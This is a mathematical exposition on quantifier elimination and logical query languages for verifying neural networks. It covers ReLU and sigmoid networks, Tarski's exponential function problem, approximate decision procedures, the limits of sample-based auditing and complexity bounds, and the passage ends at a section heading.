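School algebra contains a small case. The formula ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0), where x² abbreviates x · x, is true of b and c if the quadratic has a real root. Completing the square turns the equation into (x + b/2)² = (b² − 4c)/4. The squares of real numbers are exactly the non-negative numbers, so a suitable x exists if and only if

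b² − 4c ≥ 0.

Checking the original formula directly would mean searching all the real numbers for a root, while the new one needs only a little arithmetic. If the leading coefficient is a variable p as well, the equation can degenerate, and the equivalent formula needs more cases. In place of ∃x (px² + bx + c = 0) we get

(p ≠ 0 ∧ b² − 4pc ≥ 0) ∨ (p = 0 ∧ b ≠ 0) ∨ (p = 0 ∧ b = 0 ∧ c = 0).

Quantifier elimination over the reals needs the order symbol. Kanellakis and colleagues show this with the formula ∃x (y = x²), which is not equivalent to any combination of polynomial equations and their negations. Formulas with quantifiers can define the same sets without the order symbol, since s ≤ t is equivalent to ∃w (t = s + w²).

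Eliminating quantifiers also lets us decide whether a sentence is true. A sentence has no free variables, so once its quantifiers are gone, only comparisons between fixed numbers remain, such as 0 < 1 + 1. Tarski's *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* (1948, reprinted in 1998) defines a "decision method" as a procedure that always determines in finitely many steps whether a given sentence belongs to a certain class, here the class of true sentences. Such a method exists here because the variables range over the real numbers. Van den Bussche notes that if they range over the natural numbers instead, with the same addition and multiplication, no algorithm can decide which sentences are true.

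Tarski's procedure extends Sturm's older method for counting the roots of a polynomial in an interval. Feferman (2006), in *Tarski's Influence on Computer Science*, reports that Tarski noticed a by-product of the procedure, namely that every set of real numbers definable in FO(R) consists of finitely many intervals and single points, with algebraic numbers as endpoints. Therefore, if a formula of FO(R) can replace the network, the answer to a query with one free variable and no remaining parameters can be written as a finite list of intervals and points.

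### A formula for the network

A function f is semialgebraic if some formula φ(u₁, …, u_m, z) of FO(R) is true exactly when f(u₁, …, u_m) = z. If φ can be chosen to be linear, f is semilinear. The function x/(1 + |x|) is semialgebraic, because z = x/(1 + |x|) is equivalent to z · (1 + |x|) = x. The exponential function is not semialgebraic, so networks with activation functions built from it need separate treatment.

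ReLU networks compute semilinear functions, and we can write a suitable φ directly from their weights. Each hidden unit is either active, when its weighted sum is at least 0 and it outputs that sum, or inactive, when the sum is at most 0 and it outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the network's output is an affine function of the inputs, and each unit's condition is a linear inequality on the inputs. The formula φ is a disjunction with one case for each pattern of active and inactive units.

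The example network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has two hidden units and therefore four patterns. The first unit is active for u ≥ 0 and the second for u ≥ 1, so the pattern with only the second active would require both u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 1. Three cases remain:

φ(u, z) = (u ≤ 0 ∧ z = 0) ∨ (0 ≤ u ∧ u ≤ 1 ∧ z = u) ∨ (1 ≤ u ∧ z = 1).

The cases overlap at u = 0 and u = 1, but they agree there. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) contains an algorithm of this kind for a related class of networks with inputs between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with the inequalities for the whole input cube and adds more as it works through the layers.

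### Replacing F in the query

Suppose a user wants all inputs around which the example network is robust, in the sense that moving the input by at most 1/4 moves the output by at most 1/5. The query has one free variable, a:

∀x (|x − a| ≤ 1/4 → |F(x) − F(a)| ≤ 1/5).

Grohe and colleagues describe the evaluation for any semialgebraic f. We begin by giving each value of F a name, so that F occurs only in equations of the form z = F(u₁, …, u_m):

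∀x ∀y ∀z (|x − a| ≤ 1/4 ∧ y = F(x) ∧ z = F(a) → |y − z| ≤ 1/5).

A nested term such as F(F(x)) needs two new variables, one for the inner value and one for the outer. The quantifiers on these variables can be either "for all" or "there exists", because F has exactly one value at each input. Here "for all" is convenient because it keeps the query universal.

Now we replace y = F(x) with φ(x, y) and z = F(a) with φ(a, z). The formula no longer contains F, so it belongs to FO(R). It is true of the same values of a as before, because φ(x, y) is true exactly when f(x) = y. The last step is to eliminate ∀x, ∀y and ∀z.

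"For all" is equivalent to "not exists not", so we can look for the values of a that have a counterexample and take the complement at the end. A counterexample exists if

∃x ∃y ∃z (a − 1/4 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ a + 1/4 ∧ φ(x, y) ∧ φ(a, z) ∧ (y − z > 1/5 ∨ z − y > 1/5)).

Each φ has three cases and the last condition has two, so multiplying out gives 3 · 3 · 2 = 18 conjunctions. We can treat them one at a time, because "there exists" distributes over "or". Within each conjunction, equations determine y and z, and substitution removes both. For instance, if a ≤ 0, x lies between 0 and 1, and the output rises, then z = 0 and y = x, which leaves

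a ≤ 0 ∧ a − 1/4 ≤ x ∧ 0 ≤ x ∧ 1/5 < x ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ x ≤ a + 1/4.

### Linear inequalities

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes x from such a list. Each inequality that contains x gives either a lower or an upper bound on it. Here the lower bounds are a − 1/4, 0 and 1/5, and the upper bounds are 1 and a + 1/4. A suitable x exists if and only if each lower bound is less than or equal to each upper bound, or strictly less when either of the two is strict. Some real number then fits between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound.

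Three lower and two upper bounds give six comparisons. Four of them hold automatically when a ≤ 0: a − 1/4 ≤ 1, a − 1/4 ≤ a + 1/4, 0 ≤ 1 and 1/5 < 1. The other two are 0 ≤ a + 1/4 and 1/5 < a + 1/4. The second implies the first and is equivalent to a > −1/20, so this conjunction contributes the values −1/20 < a ≤ 0.

The same calculation shows that 12 of the other 17 conjunctions are contradictory. For example, if a ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, x is too far from a. The six that can be true are as follows.

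| Position of a | Position of x | Change in output | Values of a with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | rises | −1/20 < a ≤ 0 |
| 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | x ≤ 0 | falls | 1/5 < a ≤ 1/4 |
| 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | rises | 0 ≤ a < 4/5 |
| 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | falls | 1/5 < a ≤ 1 |
| 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | x ≥ 1 | rises | 3/4 ≤ a < 4/5 |
| a ≥ 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | falls | 1 ≤ a < 21/20 |

The third and fourth rows together cover the whole slope, so the network is not robust in this sense anywhere between 0 and 1. All six rows together give −1/20 < a < 21/20. The complement is the answer to the query:

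a ≤ −1/20 ∨ a ≥ 21/20.

At a = −1/20, the input can rise as far as 1/5, where the output is exactly 1/5 and still acceptable. Symmetrically, at the other endpoint, a = 21/20, the input can fall as far as 4/5, which lowers the output from 1 to 4/5.

The same method works for any linear query. It rewrites the quantifier-free formula inside the innermost quantifier as a disjunction of conjunctions, splitting s ≠ t into s < t or s > t, and then uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination to remove one "there exists" from each conjunction. Repeating this from the innermost quantifier outwards removes them all. This proves Tarski's theorem for the linear fragment and shows that the resulting formula is also linear.

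But the number of inequalities can grow quickly. Sixteen inequalities, half of them lower bounds and half upper bounds, become 8 · 8 = 64 after one elimination. If the new inequalities always split evenly, two further eliminations give 1,024 and then 262,144. Many of these are usually redundant, as four of the six comparisons above were, but an implementation has to find the redundant ones. Alternating quantifiers add more work, because each change from "there exists" to "for all" requires negating the current disjunction and multiplying out the result again.

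### Products of variables

Fourier–Motzkin elimination requires solving each inequality for x, which is generally impossible when variables multiply one another. The formula that returns a network's slope at a point contains such products. Tarski's procedure handles them, but its running time grows faster than any tower of powers of 2 of fixed height. *Quantifier Elimination for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (Collins, 1975) introduced the method that made Tarski's theorem usable. The method divides space into finitely many connected cells. On each cell, every polynomial in the formula is everywhere positive, everywhere negative or everywhere zero, so testing one sample point gives the truth value of every comparison throughout the cell.

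The quadratic x² + bx + c illustrates the steps. We take the variables in the order b, c, x, so the cells lie in three-dimensional space.

*Projection.* The procedure first looks for polynomials in b and c alone whose signs determine how many real roots x the quadratic has. The number changes only where b² − 4c = 0, so this one polynomial is enough. Next it does the same for b² − 4c, as a polynomial in c. For every b there is exactly one root, c = b²/4, so no condition on b is necessary. (Collins's general rule also adds polynomials such as b itself, which can be needed in other cases but here only make the cells smaller.)

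The *building up* step starts with the line of all values of b, which is a single cell. The parabola c = b²/4 then divides the plane into three cells: the region below the parabola, the parabola itself and the region above. Over the region below, the quadratic has two roots, which divide each vertical line into two points and three intervals, giving five cells. Over the parabola it has one root, giving three cells, and over the region above it has no root, giving one cell, for a total of nine.

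With b = 0, the sample values of c are −1, 0 and 1. For c = −1 we test x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2; for c = 0 we test x = −1, 0 and 1; and for c = 1 we test x = 0.

To evaluate ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0), the procedure keeps each cell of the plane that has at least one true cell above it. The quadratic is zero at x = −1 and x = 1 for c = −1, and at x = 0 for c = 0, but not at the sample point for c = 1. The answer is therefore the parabola and the region below it, where b² − 4c ≥ 0. For ∀x, the procedure keeps each cell of the plane that has only true cells above it. For example, ∀x (x² + bx + c > 0) leaves only the region above the parabola. If further quantifiers bind c and b, the procedure repeats this step in each lower dimension.

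Because each stack contains finitely many cells, Collins can treat "there exists" as a long "or" over the cells and "for all" as a long "and". This requires the number and order of the roots to stay the same throughout each base cell, and much of the paper proves that the projection ensures this. Roots can be irrational, so the algorithm stores a number such as √2 exactly, as the polynomial x² − 2 and an interval that contains only that root. Finally, the algorithm describes the selected cells by a formula. In this example the sign of b² − 4c is enough, but in general Collins adds derivatives to the projection to obtain the descriptions.

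Grohe and colleagues use a linear version, with flat surfaces instead of curved ones, in which the projection records where two surfaces intersect. The endpoints of the robustness query's answer come from such intersections. In the plane with coordinates a and x, the line x = a + 1/4, which marks the largest permitted input, meets the line x = 1/5 at a = −1/20. The line x = a − 1/4 meets x = 4/5 at a = 21/20.

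Davenport and England (2015), in *Recent Advances in Real Geometric Reasoning*, call Collins's method "remotely practicable" and describe cell decomposition as the main technique in implemented algorithms. According to Feferman, Collins's student Dennis Arnon completed the first implementation in 1979–80. In 1991, Collins and another student, Hoon Hong, published a version that often needs to construct only part of the decomposition. The applications Feferman lists, such as planning a robot's motion, involve relatively few variables, and their feasibility depends on the problem.

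### Answers in the same form as the data

Database theorists evaluated queries this way long before they applied the method to networks. Kanellakis and colleagues call the stored formula for an infinite set a generalized relation. The formula φ for the example network is such a relation, and its three conjunctions are the rows. To evaluate a query, one replaces each relation in the query with its stored formula and then eliminates the quantifiers.

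They also require the answer to come out in closed form, as a relation of the same kind as the input. A later query can then use it like any other stored data. For example, we can save the answer to the robustness query as a relation S and ask which outputs occur at robust inputs:

∃x (S(x) ∧ z = F(x)).

The answer is z = 0 ∨ z = 1, a finite combination of polynomial constraints. Tarski's theorem guarantees an answer of this form for every query in FO(R, F) on a semialgebraic function. A query that repeats a step without a fixed limit may not have one. Kanellakis and colleagues consider a recursive query that keeps applying y = 2x. Its answer contains all pairs (x, y) with y = 2x, y = 4x, y = 8x and so on, and no finite combination of polynomial constraints describes that set.

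Quantifier-free storage also limits the time a fixed query takes, because the only quantifiers to eliminate are those in the query, and their number doesn't grow with the data. Kanellakis and colleagues use this to prove that a fixed query takes time polynomial in the size of the stored formulas. They also prove the slightly stronger result that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors needs only time polynomial in the logarithm of that size.

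Polynomial time can still be slow. One of their examples selects the corner points of the convex hull of N points by discarding every point that lies inside a triangle formed by three others. The query refers to four points at once, so naive evaluation takes time proportional to N⁴, whereas specialised algorithms need about N log N. Van den Bussche calls the general picture "very optimistic", because the formulas that elimination produces can become very large. *Constraint Databases* (2000), edited by Kuper, Libkin and Jan Paredaens, collects the theory, and Grohe and colleagues refer to it for their evaluation method. In 2004, Joos Heintz and Bart Kuijpers wrote in *Constraint Databases, Data Structures and Efficient Query Evaluation* that researchers had studied the expressive power of these languages extensively but had "largely neglected" the difficulty of evaluating queries.

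### What the polynomial bound covers

The 2025 version of *Query Languages for Neural Networks* bounds the complexity of elimination by p(n)^(e(q)), where n is the length of the formula after F has been replaced, q is the number of its quantifiers, p is a polynomial and e is a doubly exponential function. For a fixed query, q is constant, so the bound is polynomial in n. Fixing the query also fixes the number of inputs, since a statement about all inputs of a network needs one quantifier for each input.

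The constants can be enormous. Collins's own bound for r variables is, up to a constant factor,

(2D)^(2^(2r+8)) · M^(2^(r+6)) · L³ · A,

where D is the highest degree in any variable, M the number of polynomials, L the length of the longest coefficient and A the number of comparisons. The robustness query has four variables, a, x, y and z, and all its polynomials have degree 1. The first factor alone is then 2^65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, although eighteen short calculations by hand were enough. As a worst-case bound for all formulas of a given shape, it establishes that the cost is polynomial for fixed r but gives little idea of the running time on a particular query.

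The bound also depends on the size of the formula for f, not the size of the network. Grohe and colleagues conclude that queries on ReLU networks are "in principle" computable in polynomial time, which holds if the quantifier-free formula is not much longer than the description of the network. The formula need not be much longer when the number of layers and inputs is fixed. For example, with one input and k units in each layer, a layer cuts each existing piece into at most k + 1 pieces, because each unit switches between active and inactive at most once on a piece. L hidden layers therefore produce at most (k + 1)^L pieces, which is polynomial in k when L is fixed.

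When L can grow, the number of pieces can be exponential. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it twenty times in succession takes 40 hidden units in twenty layers, and the result has 2²⁰ pieces between 0 and 1, more than a million. There is a much shorter formula that introduces a variable for each hidden unit. For the example network it is

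∃h₁ ∃h₂ (h₁ = max(0, u) ∧ h₂ = max(0, u − 1) ∧ z = h₁ − h₂).

The formula's length is roughly proportional to the size of the network, but it has one quantifier per hidden unit, so q is no longer fixed and the polynomial bound does not apply. A different formula is unlikely to avoid this problem in general, because Grohe and colleagues proved in 2026 that even very simple queries are NP-hard when the depth is unlimited.

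## Functions for which answers can and cannot be computed

A sentence of FO(R, F) is either true or false for any function from R^m to R, but the evaluation procedure that Grohe and colleagues describe works only for semialgebraic functions. These include the functions computed by networks whose activation function is ReLU, squared ReLU or x/(1 + |x|), because sums, products and compositions of semialgebraic functions are semialgebraic.

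Many networks use the exponential function instead. A sigmoid unit outputs σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), which lies between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, is a sigmoid rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Softmax turns scores z₁, …, z_n into probabilities by dividing each e^(zᵢ) by the sum of them all. No formula of FO(R) defines the sigmoid. If a semialgebraic function tends to 0 without reaching it as x goes to minus infinity, it shrinks like some fixed power of 1/|x|, but σ(x) shrinks about as fast as e^x, which is faster than any such power.

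A query can often be rewritten without the exponentials in a network's last layer. Suppose the example network passes its output through a sigmoid. Because σ is increasing, σ(f(x)) > 0.6 is equivalent to f(x) > ln 1.5, and the answer is every x above ln 1.5 (about 0.405). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it can be dropped from a query about which class scores highest. But a query about whether the first of three classes has a probability above 0.9 involves a sum of exponentials, and so does almost any query about a network with sigmoids in its hidden layers.

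### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski asked whether his decision method could be extended to a language with a symbol for e^x. An algorithm for that language would decide every sentence of FO(R, F) on sigmoid, tanh and softmax networks with rational weights, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to y · (1 + e^x) = e^x.

Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) review what logicians know about the question in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. Quantifier elimination fails once the language includes e^x. However, Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula is equivalent to an existential one, meaning a quantifier-free formula preceded only by "there exists" quantifiers. It follows that every set of real numbers definable in the language consists of finitely many intervals and points. The answer to a query with one free variable therefore has this form for sigmoid networks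 as well as ReLU networks, but no known method is certain to find it.

The difficulty lies in exact equality. Let P be a polynomial with integer coefficients, and consider

∃x ∃y (e^x = 2 ∧ e^y = 3 ∧ P(x, y) = 0).

The only candidates are x = ln 2 and y = ln 3, and a computer can calculate P(ln 2, ln 3) to as many decimals as we like. If the value is not 0, a nonzero digit eventually appears, but if it is 0, the computer prints zeros forever and we never learn whether a nonzero digit is still to come.

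Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory from the 1960s, would rule out such coincidences. Its version for real numbers concerns n numbers x₁, …, x_n that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a sum of rational multiples of them is 0 only if every multiplier is 0. The conjecture is that at least n of the 2n numbers x₁, …, x_n, e^(x₁), …, e^(x_n) together satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except the trivial equation 0 = 0. The exponentials of ln 2 and ln 3 are 2 and 3, which each satisfy a nontrivial equation, so the two numbers that satisfy none would have to be the logarithms. If the conjecture holds, P(ln 2, ln 3) is therefore 0 only if P is the zero polynomial, and the calculation always ends.

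In 1996, Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved that if Schanuel's conjecture holds, an algorithm can test whether a polynomial in x₁, …, x_n and their exponentials has a real zero. They also proved that such a test is enough to decide every sentence of the language. Decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so proving the language undecidable would refute Schanuel's conjecture.

In a text dated June 2026, Berarducci and Gallinaro reach the same conclusion in another way. They show, again assuming Schanuel's conjecture, that every sentence or its negation follows from a short list of axioms: the axioms of an ordered field, a differentiable function exp with exp′ = exp and exp(0) = 1, and a least upper bound for every nonempty definable set that is bounded above. A computer can then decide any sentence by listing proofs from these axioms until it finds a proof of the sentence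 or its negation. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still described the decidability of the exponential case as a conjecture, and neither Tarski's problem nor Schanuel's conjecture appears to have been settled since.

### Sigmoid networks are as hard as the exponential function

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an algorithm can verify networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer unit, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), exactly if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. Verifying these networks is therefore not an easier special case of Tarski's problem. Verification here means deciding whether some input and its output together satisfy a quantifier-free linear condition, such as one describing a safety violation. In FO(R, F) this is the negation of a universal query.

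One direction only requires rewriting each unit with e^x. For the other, linear conditions on the units have to reproduce multiplication and exponentiation. A condition can use the inverse of a sigmoid, since x = σ(a) makes a the inverse value. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is ln x. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

because the terms ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. Products of positive numbers then follow from ln a + ln b = ln(ab), and other signs from a case distinction. This covers existential formulas. To reach all the others, Isac and colleagues use a result of Macintyre and Wilkie: it is enough to decide the language with exp(1/(1 + x²)) in place of e^x, and there an algorithm can convert every formula into an existential one.

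Isac and colleagues left the removal of NLReLU to future work. A different calculation shows that the sigmoid alone is enough. Let c be the number with σ(c) = 2/3, so that e^c = 2. If p = σ(x) and q = σ(x + c), then q = 2p/(1 + p), and therefore

1/(1 + p) = 1 − q/2.

Linear conditions on sigmoids thus define the reciprocal of any number between 1 and 2 and, after rescaling, of any number in a fixed positive range. Reciprocals give squares, because 1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x), and squares give products, because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². These definitions work only for numbers within fixed bounds, but a formula can replace any number greater than 1 or less than −1 by its reciprocal and clear the denominators. The exponent 1/(1 + x²) already lies between 0 and 1, and for w in that range s = e^w is equivalent to s · (1 − σ(w)) = σ(w).

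Verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids, as Isac and colleagues note, citing earlier work. For example, if we write z for e^x, the output σ(x) + σ(2x) becomes z/(1 + z) + z²/(1 + z²), and a bound such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 becomes 1 ≤ z ≤ e. The problem then involves only polynomials in z and the constant e. Since e satisfies no polynomial equation with integer coefficients, computing it to enough decimals always settles a comparison. The substitution fails when a quantity and its exponential occur together, as they do if a condition compares an input with an output, or if a second layer applies σ to z/(1 + z).

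Even this theory does not cover some popular activation functions. GELU, which is common in language models, multiplies x by the cumulative normal distribution, which is an integral. No formula with e^x defines this integral, so a positive answer to Tarski's problem would not cover GELU.

### Sine and the integers

For sine the answer is known, and it is negative. Some networks that represent images or sound use sine units, so the case is not far-fetched. Let F stand for f(x) = sin x on the whole real line, and consider the formula

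∃p (p > 0 ∧ F(p) = 0 ∧ ∀q (0 < q ∧ q < p → ¬ F(q) = 0) ∧ F(n · p) = 0).

The first three conditions make p the smallest positive zero of sine, which is π. The last is true exactly when nπ is a zero of sine, which means n is an integer. The formula therefore defines the integers inside the reals.

We can now turn any statement about natural numbers into a query on sine by writing it with ordinary addition and multiplication and restricting each quantifier to non-negative n that satisfy the formula. An algorithm that evaluated all queries on sine would therefore decide all statements of arithmetic, which no algorithm can do.

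Even very simple queries are out of reach if the function is f(x) = sin(πx), whose zeros are the integers themselves. A polynomial equation P(x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution in integers exactly if

∃x₁ … ∃x_k (F(x₁) = 0 ∧ … ∧ F(x_k) = 0 ∧ P(x₁, …, x_k) = 0).

In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. The query for whether a solution exists is existential, with no alternation of quantifiers, and its negation is a universal query.

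Both arguments depend on infinitely many zeros. Sine has only finitely many zeros on a bounded interval, so a query that evaluates it only there cannot define the integers this way. Queries that use the sigmoid or e^x cannot define the integers either, because every set of real numbers they define is a finite union of intervals and points, and the integers are not.

### Answers with a margin of error

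*Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) showed that an algorithm can handle exponentials, sines and every other computable function if it does not have to decide exact equality and each quantifier ranges over a bounded interval. The user chooses a tolerance δ > 0. The algorithm returns either "true" or "false after tightening", where tightening replaces the 0 in each comparison t > 0 or t ≥ 0 in the formula with δ.

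We can understand the procedure by giving each formula a margin. The margin of t > 0 is the value of t. The margin of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' margins, and the margin of an "or" is the larger. "For all" takes the minimum margin over the interval, and "there exists" takes the maximum. A formula is true if its margin is positive and false if it is negative. A computer can approximate the margin as closely as needed, but it can't always tell whether the margin is exactly 0. So it returns "true" only once it has shown that the margin is above 0, and "false after tightening" only once it has shown that the margin is below δ. It can always show at least one of these, and if the margin is between 0 and δ, both answers are correct.

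The example network, with a sigmoid on its output and inputs from 0 to 10, has a maximum output of σ(1), about 0.73106. With δ = 0.001, the query whether the output always stays below 0.74 has a margin of about 0.009, so the algorithm must return "true". For a threshold of 0.7311, the margin is about 0.00004, and the algorithm may return either answer, though a small enough δ would resolve this case.

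Such answers are enough when the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as thresholds for robustness and safety usually are. An engineer who gets "false after tightening" knows that the network is unsafe or very nearly so. Such answers are not enough for properties that hold without any slack. The monotonicity formula includes the case x = y, where both outputs are equal, so its margin is never positive and the algorithm never confirms it. The algorithm also never confirms equal treatment, which requires exact equality. A user can relax monotonicity to F(x) ≤ F(y) + 0.01, which has a margin of 0.005 on the example network, and accept that the score might fall by up to 0.01. The algorithm still cannot handle limits at infinity, because their quantifiers are unbounded.

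Isac and colleagues build a similar margin into the network. They add units so that the new network can output at least 0 exactly when some input satisfies the given condition. For an "and" of two conditions with margins a and b, the added units compute −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b), which is 0 if both margins are non-negative and negative otherwise. Asking only whether the largest output is at least −ε makes the problem decidable for sigmoids as well as ReLUs.

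### Whether two queries always agree

Evaluating a query on a given f is a different problem from deciding whether two queries have the same answer on every function. The second problem arises when a database system replaces a query with one that takes less computation, or when a user wants to know whether two definitions of robustness are equivalent.

For FO(R, F), no algorithm can solve it. Let Z be the sentence

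F(0) = 0 ∧ ∀x (0 < x ∧ x < 1 → ¬ F(x) = 0) ∧ ∀x (F(x) = 0 ↔ F(x + 1) = 0),

where ↔ abbreviates implications in both directions. If Z is true of a function, 0 is a zero, and moving one step left or right from a zero leads to another, so all integers are zeros. Any other number lies a whole number of steps from a point strictly between 0 and 1, where the function is not zero. The zeros are therefore exactly the integers.

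For any statement A about the integers, let A* be the version whose quantifiers range over the zeros of F. If A is true, Z ∧ A* holds for f(x) = sin(πx). If A is false, Z ∧ A* holds for no function, so it is equivalent to 0 < 0. An algorithm that could tell whether two queries are equivalent could therefore decide whether each statement of arithmetic is true.

This proof does not apply to ReLU networks, since a piecewise linear function cannot have the integers as its set of zeros. A small change repairs it:

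F(0) = 0 ∧ ∀x (F(x) = 0 → x = 0 ∨ (x ≥ 1 ∧ F(x − 1) = 0)).

Repeatedly subtracting 1 from any zero gives more zeros until we reach 0, so every zero is a natural number and all smaller natural numbers are also zeros. A piecewise linear function has only finitely many isolated zeros, so the zeros are 0, 1, …, n for some n. Every n is possible, because the distance from x to the nearest of these numbers is a piecewise linear function with exactly these zeros.

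We can add the condition that some of the zeros solve a polynomial equation P = 0. The combined sentence is true of some ReLU network if and only if P = 0 has a solution in natural numbers, because the zeros include any given solution when n is large enough. Matiyasevich's theorem also holds for natural numbers, so no algorithm can decide whether two queries agree on all ReLU networks.

The obstacle to deciding whether two queries agree on all networks is that the networks can be of any size. For networks with at most k hidden units, the question is decidable, because we can treat the weights as variables and write "there are weights for which the two queries differ" as a sentence of FO(R). Searching through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds a difference if there is one, but never ends if the queries agree on all networks.

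### When only samples are available

A customer or regulator may be able to submit inputs and see outputs but not have the weights from which to derive a formula for f. The same questions are then much harder to answer.

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a model's output never exceeds 1, and the model is the example network, for which this is true. After any finite number of trials there is an untested point u > 1, and some distance w > 0 such that no tested input lies within w of it. The function

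(ReLU(x − u + w) − 2ReLU(x − u) + ReLU(x − u − w))/w

is a spike that rises from 0 to 1 at u and returns to 0 within a distance of w. Added to the example network, it raises the output at u to 2 and changes nothing at the tested inputs. The auditor would have seen the same outputs from either network. Choosing each input in the light of earlier outputs doesn't help, and neither does knowing the number of units, since three extra units suffice for a spike of any width. Samples therefore cannot confirm this universal query.

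Random samples support a weaker conclusion. If at least 1% of inputs violate the condition, the probability that 300 independent samples all miss them is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no violation can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of inputs drawn the same way violate the condition, though an adversary who does not draw inputs at random may still find one that does.

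The spike needs a slope of 1/w, so a known Lipschitz bound rules out small values of w. Suppose the inputs come from [0, 1]^m and the output changes by at most 10 times the distance between inputs, measured in the max norm. Then the output at any point within 0.01 of a tested input is within 0.1 of the value observed there. Each test covers a cube with sides of 0.02, so 50 evenly spaced values per feature, or 50^m tests in total, cover all the inputs. If all observed outputs are at most 0.9, no output exceeds 1.

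Choosing the points differently cannot reduce this number. Fewer than 50^m cubes of that size have too little total volume to cover [0, 1]^m, so some input lies more than 0.01 from every tested one, and the output there could differ from the observed values by more than 0.1. For two features, 2,500 tests are enough. Ten features take about 10¹⁷ tests, or three years at a billion per second, and the 784 pixels of a small image take about 10¹³³². The auditor also needs a Lipschitz bound. The Lipschitz condition is itself a universal query, so samples cannot confirm it, and computing a bound from the weights requires access to them.

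Auditing explanations runs into the same problem. In *Auditing Local Explanations Is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who collects a model's decisions and the provider's explanations of them to check whether they are consistent. They prove that this can take a very large number of queries when there are many features. The number depends heavily on the size of the region each explanation covers, because the auditor can only test an explanation against decisions on other inputs in its region, and small regions rarely contain any other inputs the auditor has collected.

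*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) uses queries to look for the largest cube around an input on which a given explanation still describes the model well enough. As one would expect from the spike argument, its certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty.

Honest explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs if the auditor knows what kind of model they describe. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study this for linear classifiers and decision trees, and find counterfactuals especially helpful. A linear classifier approves an applicant when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. The counterfactual nearest in Euclidean distance changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a single counterfactual shows whether age has any weight.

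## How much computation a query needs

An algorithm can answer every FO(R, F) query on every ReLU network, but it may take too long to be useful if the formula has many quantifiers or the network has many layers or inputs. Complexity proofs establish how fast any algorithm's running time must grow with the number of quantifiers, layers, or inputs.

### Long formulas

Collins's bound for cell decomposition is doubly exponential in the number of variables. In 1988, James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved that no method of quantifier elimination can avoid doubly exponential growth. They constructed FO(R) formulas whose length is proportional to the number of quantifiers, but whose quantifier-free equivalents all have length doubly exponential in that number.

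The tent map g(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2), which has more than a million pieces after twenty applications, is enough to produce the effect. Let φ₀(x, y) be a quantifier-free formula for y = g(x), and define

φₖ₊₁(x, y) = ∃z ∀u ∀v ((u = x ∧ v = z) ∨ (u = z ∧ v = y) → φₖ(u, v)).

The right side requires φₖ to hold for both (x, z) and (z, y), although φₖ appears in it only once. Each step therefore doubles how many times g is applied but adds only three quantifiers. The formula φ₅ has 15 quantifiers, fits on a few lines and means that applying g to x 32 times gives y. Each application doubles the number of inputs with output 1/2, so φ₅(x, 1/2) is true for exactly 2³² values of x, more than four billion.

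A quantifier-free formula needs at least one occurrence of x for each of these values. A comparison in which x occurs r times is a polynomial equation or inequality of degree at most r, so its truth value can change at no more than r points. At every isolated solution, some comparison must change its truth value. Any quantifier-free equivalent of φ₅(x, 1/2) therefore contains x more than four billion times, and the lower bound for φ₆ is the square of the one for φ₅.

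The doubling depends on a "there exists" followed by a "for all". Sentences with only one kind of quantifier take less computation to decide. John Canny proved in 1988 that existential sentences of FO(R) can be decided using memory polynomial in their length, which implies at most exponential time.

Deciding whether a linear existential sentence is true is in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Here the certificate lists which comparisons are true, and linear programming checks whether some point satisfies them all. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. No one knows whether any NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. This is the question of whether P = NP, and most researchers expect the answer to be no.

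Eduardo Sontag extended this to alternating quantifiers in 1985. He showed that deciding linear sentences that begin with "there exists" and have k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy, where level 1 is NP. At level 2, the problem is to decide whether some certificate withstands every possible objection, and each further level adds another alternating quantifier. All problems in the hierarchy have exponential-time algorithms, and if P = NP they all have polynomial-time ones. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin had proved in 1974 that deciding linear sentences takes at least exponential time when the number of blocks is unlimited.

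The formulas for robustness, counterfactuals and limits have at most three blocks. These formulas are short and the network is large, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the network.

### Two statements about ReLU networks

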